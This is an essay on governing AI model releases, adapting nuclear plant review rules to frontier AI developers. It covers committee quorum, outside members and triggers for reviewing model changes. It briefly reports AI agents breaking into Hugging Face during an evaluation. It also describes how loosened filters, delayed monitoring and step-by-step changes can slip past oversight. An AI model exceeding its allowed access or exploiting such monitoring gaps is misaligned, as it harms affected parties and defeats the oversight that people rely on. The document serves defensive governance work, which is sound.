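| Chair | No | Present | Present |
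| Dangerous-capability evaluation | No | Present | Absent |
| Alignment | No | Absent | Present |
| Security | No | Present | Present |
| Misuse safeguards | Yes | Present | Present |
| Operations and incident response | Yes | Absent | Present |
| Biology (outside member) | No | Present | Absent |
| Safety engineering (outside member) | No | Absent | Absent |
| Model training | Yes | Absent | Present |
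| Total voters | | 5 | 6 |
| Voters with line responsibility | | 1 | 3 |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

Friday's meeting fails even though more people came. It would pass if the head of training presented the model and answered questions but did not vote, leaving five voters, two of them with line responsibility.

The limit prevents line managers from deciding a vote by themselves. If five people vote and a simple majority wins, three managers with a stake in the release could decide the outcome, while two would need a vote from another member. If all nine members attend and the line managers still have only two votes, they need three votes from other members. The offsite board's rule would be weaker here, because a minority of nine can be as many as four, and those four would need only one more vote.

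The corrected Friday meeting still has a serious gap, because nobody there knows any biology. If the main worry about the model is that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the committee satisfies its numerical rules but can't answer the question it met to consider. The developer should also require the specialist in each danger under discussion, or an alternate with the same expertise, to attend.

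The number of alternates also needs a limit. Applying Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's limit of one third to the people voting would allow one alternate in a meeting of five. A vice chair, also without line responsibility, could stand in for the chair. The weakest meeting the rules allow would then consist of the vice chair, two managers whose own work is under review, one other regular member and one alternate. That might be adequate for a minor update. For a model much more capable than anything the company has released, a quorum of seven would be safer.

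Schuett and colleagues also warned that if a board sets its quorum or required majority too high, it may be unable to adopt decisions, which biases it towards inaction. In a release review, failure to reach quorum delays the launch if the committee's advice is required, but if executives may go ahead without it, as OpenAI's can, the model can be released with no committee review.

### Why AI companies need people from outside

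The nuclear rules don't require review committees to include anyone from outside the company. Specialists from head office could fill most of the seats on Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's offsite board. The company also allowed members from other organisations but didn't reserve any seats for them.

Choosing reviewers from among employees outside the plant makes sense for a company with several plants and a distant head office. An AI developer usually has no equivalent group of employees. Its staff work on a small number of models, and many own shares whose value depends on how well those models sell. Someone in another department is less involved in a launch but may have just as much money at stake. The nearest equivalent of a reviewer from outside the plant is therefore someone from outside the company.

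Early attempts to bring in outsiders went badly. Schuett and colleagues studied ethics boards, which they defined as groups meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. Google announced an outside advisory council of eight members in 2019 and shut it down a week later, after protests over some of the appointments. At Axon, a police supplier, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first.

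Google's council might have survived with a better selection process. Axon's board had worked for three years, but its problem was that the company could leave it out of a major decision. The resignations drew attention to this problem but also removed most of the people who had objected.

Schuett and colleagues offered options for avoiding such failures and stressed that no single design suits every company. They thought a special formation committee would often be the best way to appoint the first members, since the company's directors may lack the time or expertise. A board that later fills its own vacancies is more independent. They argued that a company should be able to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. They also preferred indirect funding. Meta pays for its Oversight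 Board, which rules on content moderation, through a trust that it funds several years ahead.

OpenAI has since tried a different approach, putting outsiders on a committee of its directors. The Safety and Security Committee was hardly independent when OpenAI (2024) set it up that May, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it. By September the company had announced a committee without him.

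When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI required the committee's chair to be a director of the non-profit foundation and barred the chair from the for-profit company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, could still attend that board's meetings and receive its information. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general set the same condition, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

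These terms are more secure in one way than anything Schuett and colleagues proposed, because OpenAI agreed to them with a public authority and can't rewrite them alone. They are also narrower, since the memorandum contains no rule against removing committee members for their decisions. Fortune (2025) reported shortly afterwards that the three members other than Kolter also sat on the for-profit board.

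### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's committee

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to align advanced AI with human interests. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models.

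On the for-profit board, Christiano is an observer without a vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards of directors, but OpenAI's own account is more precise. The difference matters because the two attorneys general had demanded a director who serves only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. Shortly before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't named one. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer.

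The appointment improves the committee's expertise because Kolter now has a colleague with first-hand knowledge of alignment and dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI's published descriptions of the members still mention no biology specialist, so the committee presumably relies on others for advice on that subject.

The case also shows how few people can do this work. Those who know enough to challenge a frontier developer have often worked for one, tested its models for a government, or, like Christiano, done both. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his earlier government role was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that concern national security. A rule against anyone who had ever worked for the developer would have excluded him, but a three-year cooling-off period would not have, since he left OpenAI in 2021.

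OpenAI addressed the most obvious conflict in a footnote to its announcement. In his government role, Christiano will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal is sensible, because an official who also oversees safety at OpenAI shouldn't evaluate its competitors' models. But the government's testing centre loses his help with testing, the work he was best known for there. When the pool of reviewers is this small, appointing one to an institution often deprives another of their help.

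The footnote covers only his government work. It includes no rule on what he should do if OpenAI's committee has to weigh a test result from the government centre, or on whether he may discuss OpenAI's unreleased models with colleagues there. A developer that appoints someone in a similar position should write both rules before the first meeting.

### Terms for an outside member

Financial conflicts of interest are among the hardest to check, though they are the easiest to describe. A former employee may still own shares, and at a fast-growing company even a small holding can be worth far more than any fee for committee work. A consulting contract is worth less but gives the company more direct influence, because the company can decline to renew it. OpenAI's announcement of Christiano's appointment doesn't mention pay or shares, so readers can't tell from it whether the question of a financial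 conflict arose or how the company settled it.

The California memorandum requires a majority of the for-profit board to be independent. These directors may not be employees or managers, and may have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, but the board itself decides who meets this test. A release review committee needs stricter rules. Outside members should own no shares or options in the developer or its close competitors, do no paid consulting for them, and publish a statement of their interests every year. Someone who is not on the company's payroll should decide doubtful cases.

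Outside members have to see things the company has good reason to keep secret, such as weaknesses in its security or instructions a model gave for making a toxin. They must therefore accept a duty of confidentiality, but it shouldn't prevent them from saying publicly that they disagreed with a release or resigned over safety.

Christiano's first months on the OpenAI board offer some evidence about general opinions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimates of that risk were 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. In a November podcast interview, which he gave as a private citizen, he argued that AI companies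 should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

So a seat on the committee has not kept him from criticising the industry. It's still unclear whether he could tell the public that he had opposed a particular release. A company can tolerate general warnings more easily than a statement that it overruled its own reviewer.

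The formal terms for access to unreleased models may also be better than the practice. Schuett and colleagues warned that a company that supplies all of a board's information can leave things out, send them late, or bury them in long documents. They advised boards to combine several sources and to build relationships with a few trusted employees. The California memorandum gives OpenAI's foundation strong formal access rights. The for-profit company must provide reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

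But members need time and help to use such rights. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and all the committee's members are part-time. A member with a few hours before a meeting will read the summary. To do more, an outside member needs an account on the unreleased model, the complete test results, and at least one assistant who can run further tests. Embedded assessors like those at OpenAI could supply some of this evidence.

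Pay also depends on the workload. Axon's board held two official meetings a year, and its members got $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. If a release review committee met twice a month, and each review took a day and a half of reading and half a day of discussion, its members would work 48 days a year, or roughly one day a week. Few qualified people could do that for expenses alone. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, who work part-time, reportedly earn six-figure sums. A developer should pay members a fixed fee set for the whole term, with no shares or bonus, so that they don't lose money by voting against a release.

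A company that appoints reviewers for one year at a time, as OpenAI does with its Safety Advisory Group, can remove them without dismissing them by not renewing their terms. A single, non-renewable term of three or four years would avoid this, since members would have no reason to please the people who make appointments. The directors' safety committee should be able to end a term early only for misconduct or failure to do the work, and should give its reasons in writing.

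Formal protection may still fail in a serious dispute. OpenAI's directors used their power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days. Of the directors who served on that board, only Adam D'Angelo still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy. People leave boards for many reasons, but a reviewer thinking of opposing a powerful executive will know this history. It is one reason to appoint at least two outside members and to require one of them for a quorum on major releases. A lone outsider is easy to isolate or replace, and if two leave over the same decision, the company will find it much harder to blame a clash of personalities.

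## Deciding which model changes must be reviewed

Axon's ethics board had capable members, but the company announced its drone plan without consulting them. Review triggers are meant to prevent that, but it is hard to decide what they should cover. An AI developer may change a model, the software around it or the rules for using it several times a week. A committee of nine can't study every change, but if staff send it only the changes that worry them, the committee relies on the same staff judgement it is supposed to check.

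To decide which changes must be reviewed, nuclear plant operators compare each proposed change with a written account of why the plant is safe. AI developers have nothing quite like that account, so a developer that copies this method has to find a substitute.

### The nuclear test for changes

The written account is the final safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant, analyses possible accidents and shows that the plant's equipment would handle them. Staff who propose a change first decide whether it is technically sound, then apply 10 CFR 50.59, the rule from the pump example, to find out whether the company needs the NRC's permission. The NRC treated these as separate questions in its comments on draft industry guidance. A sound change may still need permission because it may take the plant outside the analysis that the NRC accepted.

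Staff screen a proposed change before deciding whether to evaluate it in full. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as an addition, removal or modification that affects a job the plant's design relies on, the way staff or equipment perform or control that job, or an evaluation showing that the job will get done. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, argued that a change affecting none of these could never need the NRC's approval, so staff should screen it out and save the effort of a full evaluation.

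If a change doesn't screen out, staff evaluate it against eight criteria. The company needs a licence amendment if the change would:

1. make an accident in the safety analysis report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of a malfunction of such equipment more than minimally worse;
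5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. make possible a malfunction of such equipment with a result that the report does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of analysis that the report describes.

A single yes is enough to require review. If every answer is no and the technical specifications stay the same, the company may go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation that explains why.

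The last criterion stops a company from making a doubtful change look acceptable by changing the calculation method. Staff may adjust part of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same as before, and they may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose.

A change can pass this test and still reduce a plant's safety margin somewhat. In draft replies to public comments, the NRC (2020) explained that a company doesn't need an amendment if the existing analysis already covers conditions worse than any the change could produce. Staff therefore only have to show that a new pump, for example, fits within an analysis the NRC has already accepted, rather than prove again that the whole plant is safe. They can often do this in a few pages.

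Making the wording workable took years. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, asked the NRC's commissioners to let the public comment on new guidance, partly because the industry and the agency's staff disagreed about what the rule required. The NRC amended the rule in 1999. According to NEI, the main improvements were allowing changes with minimal safety impact and defining more clearly what staff could screen out. An AI developer that writes "significant change" into its policy should expect similar disputes and keep a record of decided cases so that its teams interpret the phrase the same way.

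### What the onsite committee sees regardless

The test determines whether the NRC must approve a change. The onsite committee reviews a broader set of changes, defined in a separate list. The pump went to the committee regardless of the screening result. At Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, that result affected whether the committee reviewed a change only for required procedures, probably because plants revise procedures much more often than they replace equipment.

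The table sets that list beside a proposed equivalent for a release review committee.

| What had to go to the onsite committee | Proposed AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Changes to systems or equipment that affect nuclear safety | New frontier models, and changes to safeguards that the safety case relies on |
| Tests and experiments that affect nuclear safety | Tests that run a model with its safeguards off or give it unusual access |
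| Required procedures and programs, and changes to them that need a full evaluation | Rules for monitoring, suspending accounts and withdrawing a model, if a change to them doesn't screen out |
| Changes to the technical specifications or licence | Changes to the limits in the approved safety case |
| Changes that weaken quality assurance commitments | Dropping a safety test or weakening a promise in the safety framework |
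| Anything else the plant manager thinks affects nuclear safety | Anything a release manager or committee member refers |
| Violations of the technical specifications, and events reportable to the NRC | Breaches of release conditions, and serious incidents |
| Operations, reviewed for potential hazards | Regular reports on how people and AI agents are using the models |
| Special investigations that the plant manager or the offsite board's chair requests | Investigations that the chief executive or the board safety committee requests |

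Tests and experiments may need review too, although AI developers might leave them out because they look like part of the safety work. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, and a committee that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to look at that evaluation.

### When the new part is software

The closest nuclear case to a model update is the replacement of old controls with digital ones. The industry wrote separate guidance for it, NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020). The NRC's *RG 1.187, Rev. 2* lists the final version from May 2020, which followed the February text.

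Nuclear plant staff don't have to send every software change for full review. They may screen out a simple device, such as a transmitter with one input and one output, if they can test it comprehensively, its makers used a good design process and it has a long record of use. A large AI model fails most of these conditions. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of what users might ask, and a new model has no operating record. So a new frontier model should always get a full review, however well its predecessor behaved.

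Replacing one digital device with another isn't automatically a like-for-like swap, since the new one may respond at a different speed or fail in a different way. The same is true of a model update, even if the new version scores better on every test, because users may have built systems that rely on the old version's behavior, such as stopping to ask for confirmation.

The main concern in NEI's guidance is common cause failure. A plant has duplicate safety systems, but if they all run the same software, one error can disable them all. Most digital changes to these systems therefore need a full evaluation. An AI developer creates a similar weakness if it uses one model to do a task, monitor the work and grade the safety tests, because a flaw in that model could affect all three. A proposal to replace a separate monitoring model with another copy of the working model should therefore get a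 full evaluation, even if the copy performs better.

The nuclear industry's original rule required a full evaluation of every switch between manual and automatic action and every change to the controls that operators use. The 2020 guidance lets staff judge the effect of each change to the controls instead. AI developers would do better to start with the stricter rule, because they have much less experience with software taking over human approval steps. They can relax the rule once they have reviewed enough cases.

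### What to compare a model with

The nuclear test depends on the safety analysis report, which records the pressures, temperatures and protective systems that engineers chose for a reactor and why they chose them. AI developers don't choose a model's abilities this way. They train the model and then test it to find out what it can do, so they have no original design to compare a change against.

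The most obvious substitute is the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison. But GPT-5.4 Thinking was also OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High ability in cyberattacks, and the company based those safeguards on its work on a different model, GPT-5.3 Codex. A reviewer who compared the new model only with GPT-5.2 Thinking would have learned how much its abilities had changed, but not whether its safeguards were adequate for its new level of danger.

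The last approved safety case is a better baseline because it connects the model's abilities to its safeguards. Suppose the case for a coding model rests on three claims: that the model can't attack a well-defended network without expert help, that a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with such attacks, and that a monitor stops any agent that starts one. Staff can check a proposed change against each claim. Better hacking skills could invalidate the first, a looser filter the second, and a slower monitor the third. OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report already contain much of the same material, so a developer with similar documents wouldn't have to write a safety case from scratch.

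An AI model's safety case is a weaker baseline than a nuclear safety analysis because its evidence shows what testers got the model to do, which may be less than it can do. If users later find a better way to prompt the model, it becomes more dangerous even though the developer has changed nothing. New findings about a model, from inside or outside the company, should therefore trigger a review in the same way as a proposed change.

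The company also writes its own safety case, and a vague one is easier to stay within. If the company claims only that its safeguards are "robust", no change will contradict the case. To be a useful baseline, the case needs numerical limits, the exact versions of the tests, and a list of the tools, permissions and user groups it covers, so that anything not on the list counts as a change.

The safety case will still have gaps, and a release review committee should reject any argument staff may make that a change can't make things worse than the analysis if no analysis exists. The NRC rejected this argument for digital controls. In its view, the lack of an earlier safety analysis doesn't rule out a malfunction with a different result. The same rule should apply to models because a safety case is least likely to cover their most novel uses.

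Nuclear regulators have found that the questions used to decide which changes need review must suit the baseline. In June 2026, the NRC accepted an alternative to the criteria of 10 CFR 50.59 for certain newer plants (Federal Register, 2026). PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) explains that these plants rely more on calculations of how likely accidents are, so the older criteria may not readily apply.

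Safety tests for AI also change faster than reactor calculations. If the committee had to approve every new test, developers might keep using outdated ones. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 NRC proposal that would let companies change some analytical methods without prior approval if they used an NRC-approved program to check them. A release review committee could likewise approve a procedure for validating tests, such as running the old and new tests on the same model, and then let the evaluation team replace individual tests without asking the committee each time.

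### Triggers that developers and lawmakers use

At OpenAI, the main trigger for review is a "plausible chance" that a model will reach a capability threshold not covered by an existing Safeguards Report. The 2025 framework's examples include small updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. But staff can discover unexpected abilities only by testing for them, so they need to run at least a quick set of tests on every update, even those they think harmless.

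Several early frameworks based this decision on effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase. The wide spread suggests that nobody knew how large an increase was dangerous. One advantage of using compute is that staff can calculate it before training ends, and a product team can't easily dispute the result.

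Reviews triggered by elapsed time catch slower improvements. The same Anthropic policy required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and other improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind aimed to reassess after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A fixed interval doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones, but it triggers a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. Both companies have since revised these frameworks.

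The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the nuclear test. Developers that sign it must update a model's safety report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their justification for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools and more computing power per answer. If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. Developers must also normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

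The code also has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, normally one that has been through the full assessment. The new model must not introduce a materially different risk scenario or score higher, beyond a negligible margin of error, on relevant quick tests of dangerous ability. The developer must also know of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk. These conditions closely resemble the nuclear questions about whether a change would make accidents more frequent or create a different type of accident.

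California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. Instead, large developers must describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. A company can choose a definition that suits its products, but it must publish it in advance.

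On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that the whole industry adopt common capability thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each one. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

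The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found more capable models harder to monitor. The proposal follows a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to agree in advance which monitoring improvements they would need at each threshold. OpenAI's text doesn't specify what perplexity would mark the first threshold. Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

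Perplexity could work well as a trigger for reviewing a newly trained model because it is a number that is hard to dispute, provided developers measure it on the same text and in the same way. It would be of little use for most other changes. For example, giving a model access to customers' bank accounts does not change its perplexity.

The table shows which changes each trigger would catch.

| Trigger | Much more training | New tools | Weaker safeguards | New internal use |
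|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold (OpenAI, 2025) | Yes | If significant | If the Safeguards Report no longer fits | If a major advance in agents |
| Increase in training compute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Elapsed time | At the next deadline | At the next deadline | At the next deadline | At the next deadline |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | If material | If material | Depends on the effect on the model's risks |
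| California's law | If released | The developer decides | The developer decides | No report required |
| Perplexity (OpenAI's proposal) | Yes | No | No | No |

### Changes that involve no new training

Giving a model a new tool can matter more than months of extra training. A model that can only write text can explain how to exploit a weakness in a website, but it can try the attack itself if it has a web browser and a place to run code. Broader permissions can also have a large effect. An agent that can read a company's files can leak them, and if it can also edit them, it can destroy them. A developer should record the permissions for each tool separately, so that a move from reading to writing counts as a change.

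Safeguards often change because they annoy people, such as users whose harmless questions are refused by a filter or engineers who find that monitoring slows the product down. Each complaint may be fair, and relaxing one safeguard may not noticeably change the estimated risk if several others remain. Newer reactor rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow a change without approval only if, among other conditions, it causes no more than a minimal decrease in defence in depth, the practice of having several independent layers of protection. An AI developer could adopt the same condition, so that staff can't justify removing each layer by pointing to the others.

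Giving a model to new users can also invalidate its safety case. A developer might first offer 200 vetted companies a model that is good at finding security flaws, and later offer it to everyone. The model and its filters stay the same, but the developer can no longer argue that only trustworthy people can use it. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some changes of this sort, including releasing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it, if they mean the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

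Staff may give an internally deployed model access to source code, unreleased research and the systems that train its successors. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because nothing reaches the public, but Anthropic has recently treated it as a separate risk. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will not use a new frontier model in research on upcoming models for the first 14 days after training it. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The 14-day rule has a clear trigger, the end of training, but applies only to models that advance the frontier. An older model that is allowed to run experiments for the first time would need a separate rule.

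### An illustrative quarter of 60 changes

Suppose a developer makes 60 changes in a quarter. At screening, an employee checks whether a change affects what a model can do, what it can reach, who can use it, a safeguard, or a test that the safety case relies on. If it affects none of these, the team may proceed. Otherwise a qualified reviewer, who doesn't work on the change and whom the committee has approved for the subject, answers five questions adapted from the nuclear criteria:

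1. Could the change make a harm that the safety case covers more than slightly more likely?
2. Could it make such a harm more than slightly worse?
3. Could it allow a kind of harm, or a kind of safeguard failure, that the safety case does not cover?
4. Would it exceed or move a limit in the safety case?
5. Would it replace a test with one that nobody has validated under the committee's procedure?

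The reviewer can approve the change if every answer is no. If any answer is yes or "don't know", the change goes to the full committee. Changes on the mandatory list, such as a new frontier model, go to the full committee whatever the answers.

| Route | Changes | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared at screening | 45 | Page layouts, prices, help pages, repairs to the billing system |
| Single qualified reviewer | 12 | Small filter updates, another group of vetted customers |
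| Full committee | 3 | A new frontier model, a change to monitoring, a new internal use |

The earlier workload estimate assumed that each outside member spends two days on a review. At that rate, 60 full reviews in a quarter would take each member 120 days, but a quarter has only about 65 working days. Three reviews would take six days. These numbers are invented, and a developer with many agent products might have to send the committee far more than three changes a quarter.

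Four of the 60 changes show how the questions work.

| Proposed change | Does it screen out? | Answers to the five questions | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show tables more neatly in the chat window | Yes | Not needed | Cleared at screening |
| Loosen a filter that refuses too many chemistry questions | No, it affects a safeguard | All no | Single reviewer |
| Check agents' actions every ten minutes instead of one by one | No, it affects a safeguard | Harm could be worse; a limit moves | Full committee |
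| Let an approved model start training experiments by itself | No, it affects what the model can reach | New kinds of harm possible | Full committee |

The filter's reviewer has a test set of 1,000 dangerous requests. The version the committee last approved let 10 through, and the new version lets through 18. That is below the safety case's limit of 50, and the increase of 8 counts as slight because the committee defined a slight increase as fewer than 10. The update also helps many students with their homework, so the reviewer approves it.

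The monitoring change means the monitor no longer stops harmful actions before they take effect, which the safety case relied on. An agent could delete a database or send confidential files to a stranger in the ten minutes before the monitor reports it. The change is the only one that looks minor, because it alters a single setting, saves money and leaves the model untouched, and in tests the monitor recognises as many harmful actions as before. NEI gives a similar example from nuclear plants, where replacing an instrument's instantaneous readings with time averages can harm a safety function even though nothing is broken.

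The training experiments need no new model or public release, so a rule that requires review only in those cases would not cover them. The approved safety case covered a model that answered engineers' questions. It contains no analysis of what the model might do with a large share of the company's computers, or whether it could influence the training of its successor. The reviewer can't use that lack of analysis as a reason to answer no to the third question.

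Mistakes at screening are harder to catch because no reviewer sees the 45 cleared changes. NRC inspectors periodically check how plants apply 10 CFR 50.59, but an AI developer has no equivalent inspector. The committee can partly make up for this by examining a random sample. If three of the 45 should not have been cleared, a sample of six has about a 36% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 15 has about a 71% chance. The committee would therefore need to examine about a third of the cleared changes, or keep sampling over several quarters, to be likely to catch a problem of this size.

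### How small steps get around the test

The filter update was acceptable by itself. But suppose the team makes four more like it, each in response to reasonable complaints, and the reviewer compares each new filter with the one it replaces.

| Update | Dangerous requests let through, out of 1,000 | Increase since the previous version | Increase since the committee's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 10 | | |
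| First | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| Third | 34 | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 42 | 8 | 32 |
| Fifth | 50 | 8 | 40 |

Each update lets through fewer than 10 additional dangerous requests, and the total never exceeds the limit of 50. Yet the filter now lets through five times as many as the version the committee approved. Different teams may have made these changes without knowing of each other, but a team could also do this deliberately to avoid the committee.

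A cumulative rule measures each change from the last version that the full committee approved. The second update then counts as an increase of 16 and goes to the committee. If the committee accepts it, 26 becomes the new baseline. A single reviewer must not be able to move the baseline, because small increases could then add up again without reaching the committee.

The nuclear rule solves only part of this problem. When staff evaluate a change, the eCFR text requires them to treat the safety analysis report as if it already included the changes evaluated since its last update. They therefore compare a new pump with the plant as it is now, which helps them notice if two changes interact badly. But each minimal increase can then become part of the starting point for the next one. An AI developer needs to compare each change with the current system, to find interactions, and with the last version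 the committee approved, to find the total increase.

Adding up numbers works for a filter but not for changes of different kinds. An agent might gain a web browser one month, the ability to store passwords the next, and permission to work overnight without supervision the month after. A reviewer might see little danger in any one of these changes, but together they would let the agent log in to a stranger's account with nobody watching. The developer should keep one running list of changes for each model and its tools, and the reviewer should answer the five questions for the whole list as well as for the latest item. The committee should also review the list after a fixed number of entries, perhaps ten, even if every reviewer has answered no each time.

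## Preparing and holding reviews while models change quickly

Even if the right changes reach a committee, its advice is of little use if it comes after they have gone live. Nuclear plants have a milder version of this problem. A valve may need new operating instructions three weeks before the onsite committee's next meeting. Plants therefore have rules that let staff make some changes quickly while others wait.

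### Meeting dates and release dates

The onsite committee meets at least monthly and the offsite board at least every six months, whereas OpenAI released a major model about every two months in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.6 came out around mid-July, judging by the dates in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. OpenAI cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, as the newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. On November 5, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

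A board that met in early July and early January would have missed all four decisions, though it could have looked for a pattern in them afterwards. A monthly committee could have met before each decision, but a change ready the day after a meeting might have waited four weeks.

The monthly meeting is a minimum. A release review committee could reserve half a day every two weeks, which matches the earlier estimate of its members' workload, and cancel the session when it has nothing to review. A change that became ready on a random day would then wait a week on average. Fixed dates would also help outside members, who would probably miss many meetings called at a day's notice.

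Periodic reviews, such as the check of each model's running list of changes, need a rule for when they run late. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group allowed most of its audits that were due every two years to be up to 90 days late, but a late audit did not postpone the next one. If each late review postponed the next, a team that always finished its six-monthly review two months late would complete three reviews in two years instead of four.

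### How plants keep small changes moving

At Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, the plant manager could designate procedures, or whole classes of them, for a qualified reviewer to check in place of the onsite committee. The reviewer could not be the procedure's author and had to consider whether people from other disciplines should also review it. Staff still checked whether the change needed the NRC's approval. The manager had to designate the procedures in writing, which left a record of what the committee no longer reviewed and who had made that decision.

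This method suits AI well, and the single reviewers in the example of 60 changes already use it. The developer should change it so that the committee decides what single reviewers may handle, because a release manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to move awkward subjects off the agenda.

Plants also allow temporary changes to approved procedures, as long as the changes keep the procedure's intent. Two staff members who know the affected area can approve such a change immediately. For the main operating, maintenance and emergency procedures, at least one of them must hold an active senior reactor operator's licence. The committee or a qualified reviewer then examines the change, and the designated manager must approve it within 14 days after it takes effect. AI developers can use this method too, but only for a narrow set of changes.

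A hold point is a marked place in a test or inspection procedure where work must stop until an authorized person lets it continue. Mechanics installing a pump, for example, might have to wait while an inspector looks at a seal that the casing will later hide. Hold points suit AI especially well because software can enforce them. OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room in November 2026. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company requires staff to link every research job that uses AI agents to an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

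If a system blocks every job that lacks a link to an approved safety case, a busy manager can't get an exception by arguing for one. But the link proves only that someone approved a case, and a researcher could link a new kind of job to an old case. A qualified reviewer should confirm that the case covers the job before the job is allowed to run.

Plants can also install or test a part that doesn't meet its specification, if this does no harm and doesn't make the fault harder to find and correct. Staff must decide what to do about the fault before they rely on the part for safety. When a type of component has performed badly, they consider replacing it in phases so that they can watch the first few in service. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber in phases. The new model went to selected customers, while the older GPT-5.6 Cyber became available to everyone in the same access program. OpenAI planned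 to widen access to the new model over the following weeks. A committee could put a hold point before that step and ask to see how the first customers had used the new model.

### Why the 14-day rule fails for open weights

The temporary-change rule lets staff change a written procedure first and get a formal review later, but only if the procedure's purpose stays the same. It doesn't cover equipment changes, such as installing the new pump, so it isn't a precedent for releasing a model and reviewing it within the next two weeks.

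Every review of an open-weight release has to finish before publication, because other people will have copies of the model afterward. If the committee finds after publication that the model gives useful help with making a toxin, it can recommend a warning but not a withdrawal.

A late review can do harm even if the company can still withdraw the model or restore an old filter, because neither step takes back answers users have already received. The filter update described earlier let through 8 more dangerous requests in every 1,000. If users sent 500 such requests a day, the model would answer 4 more of them each day, or 56 in the 14 days before a review was due.

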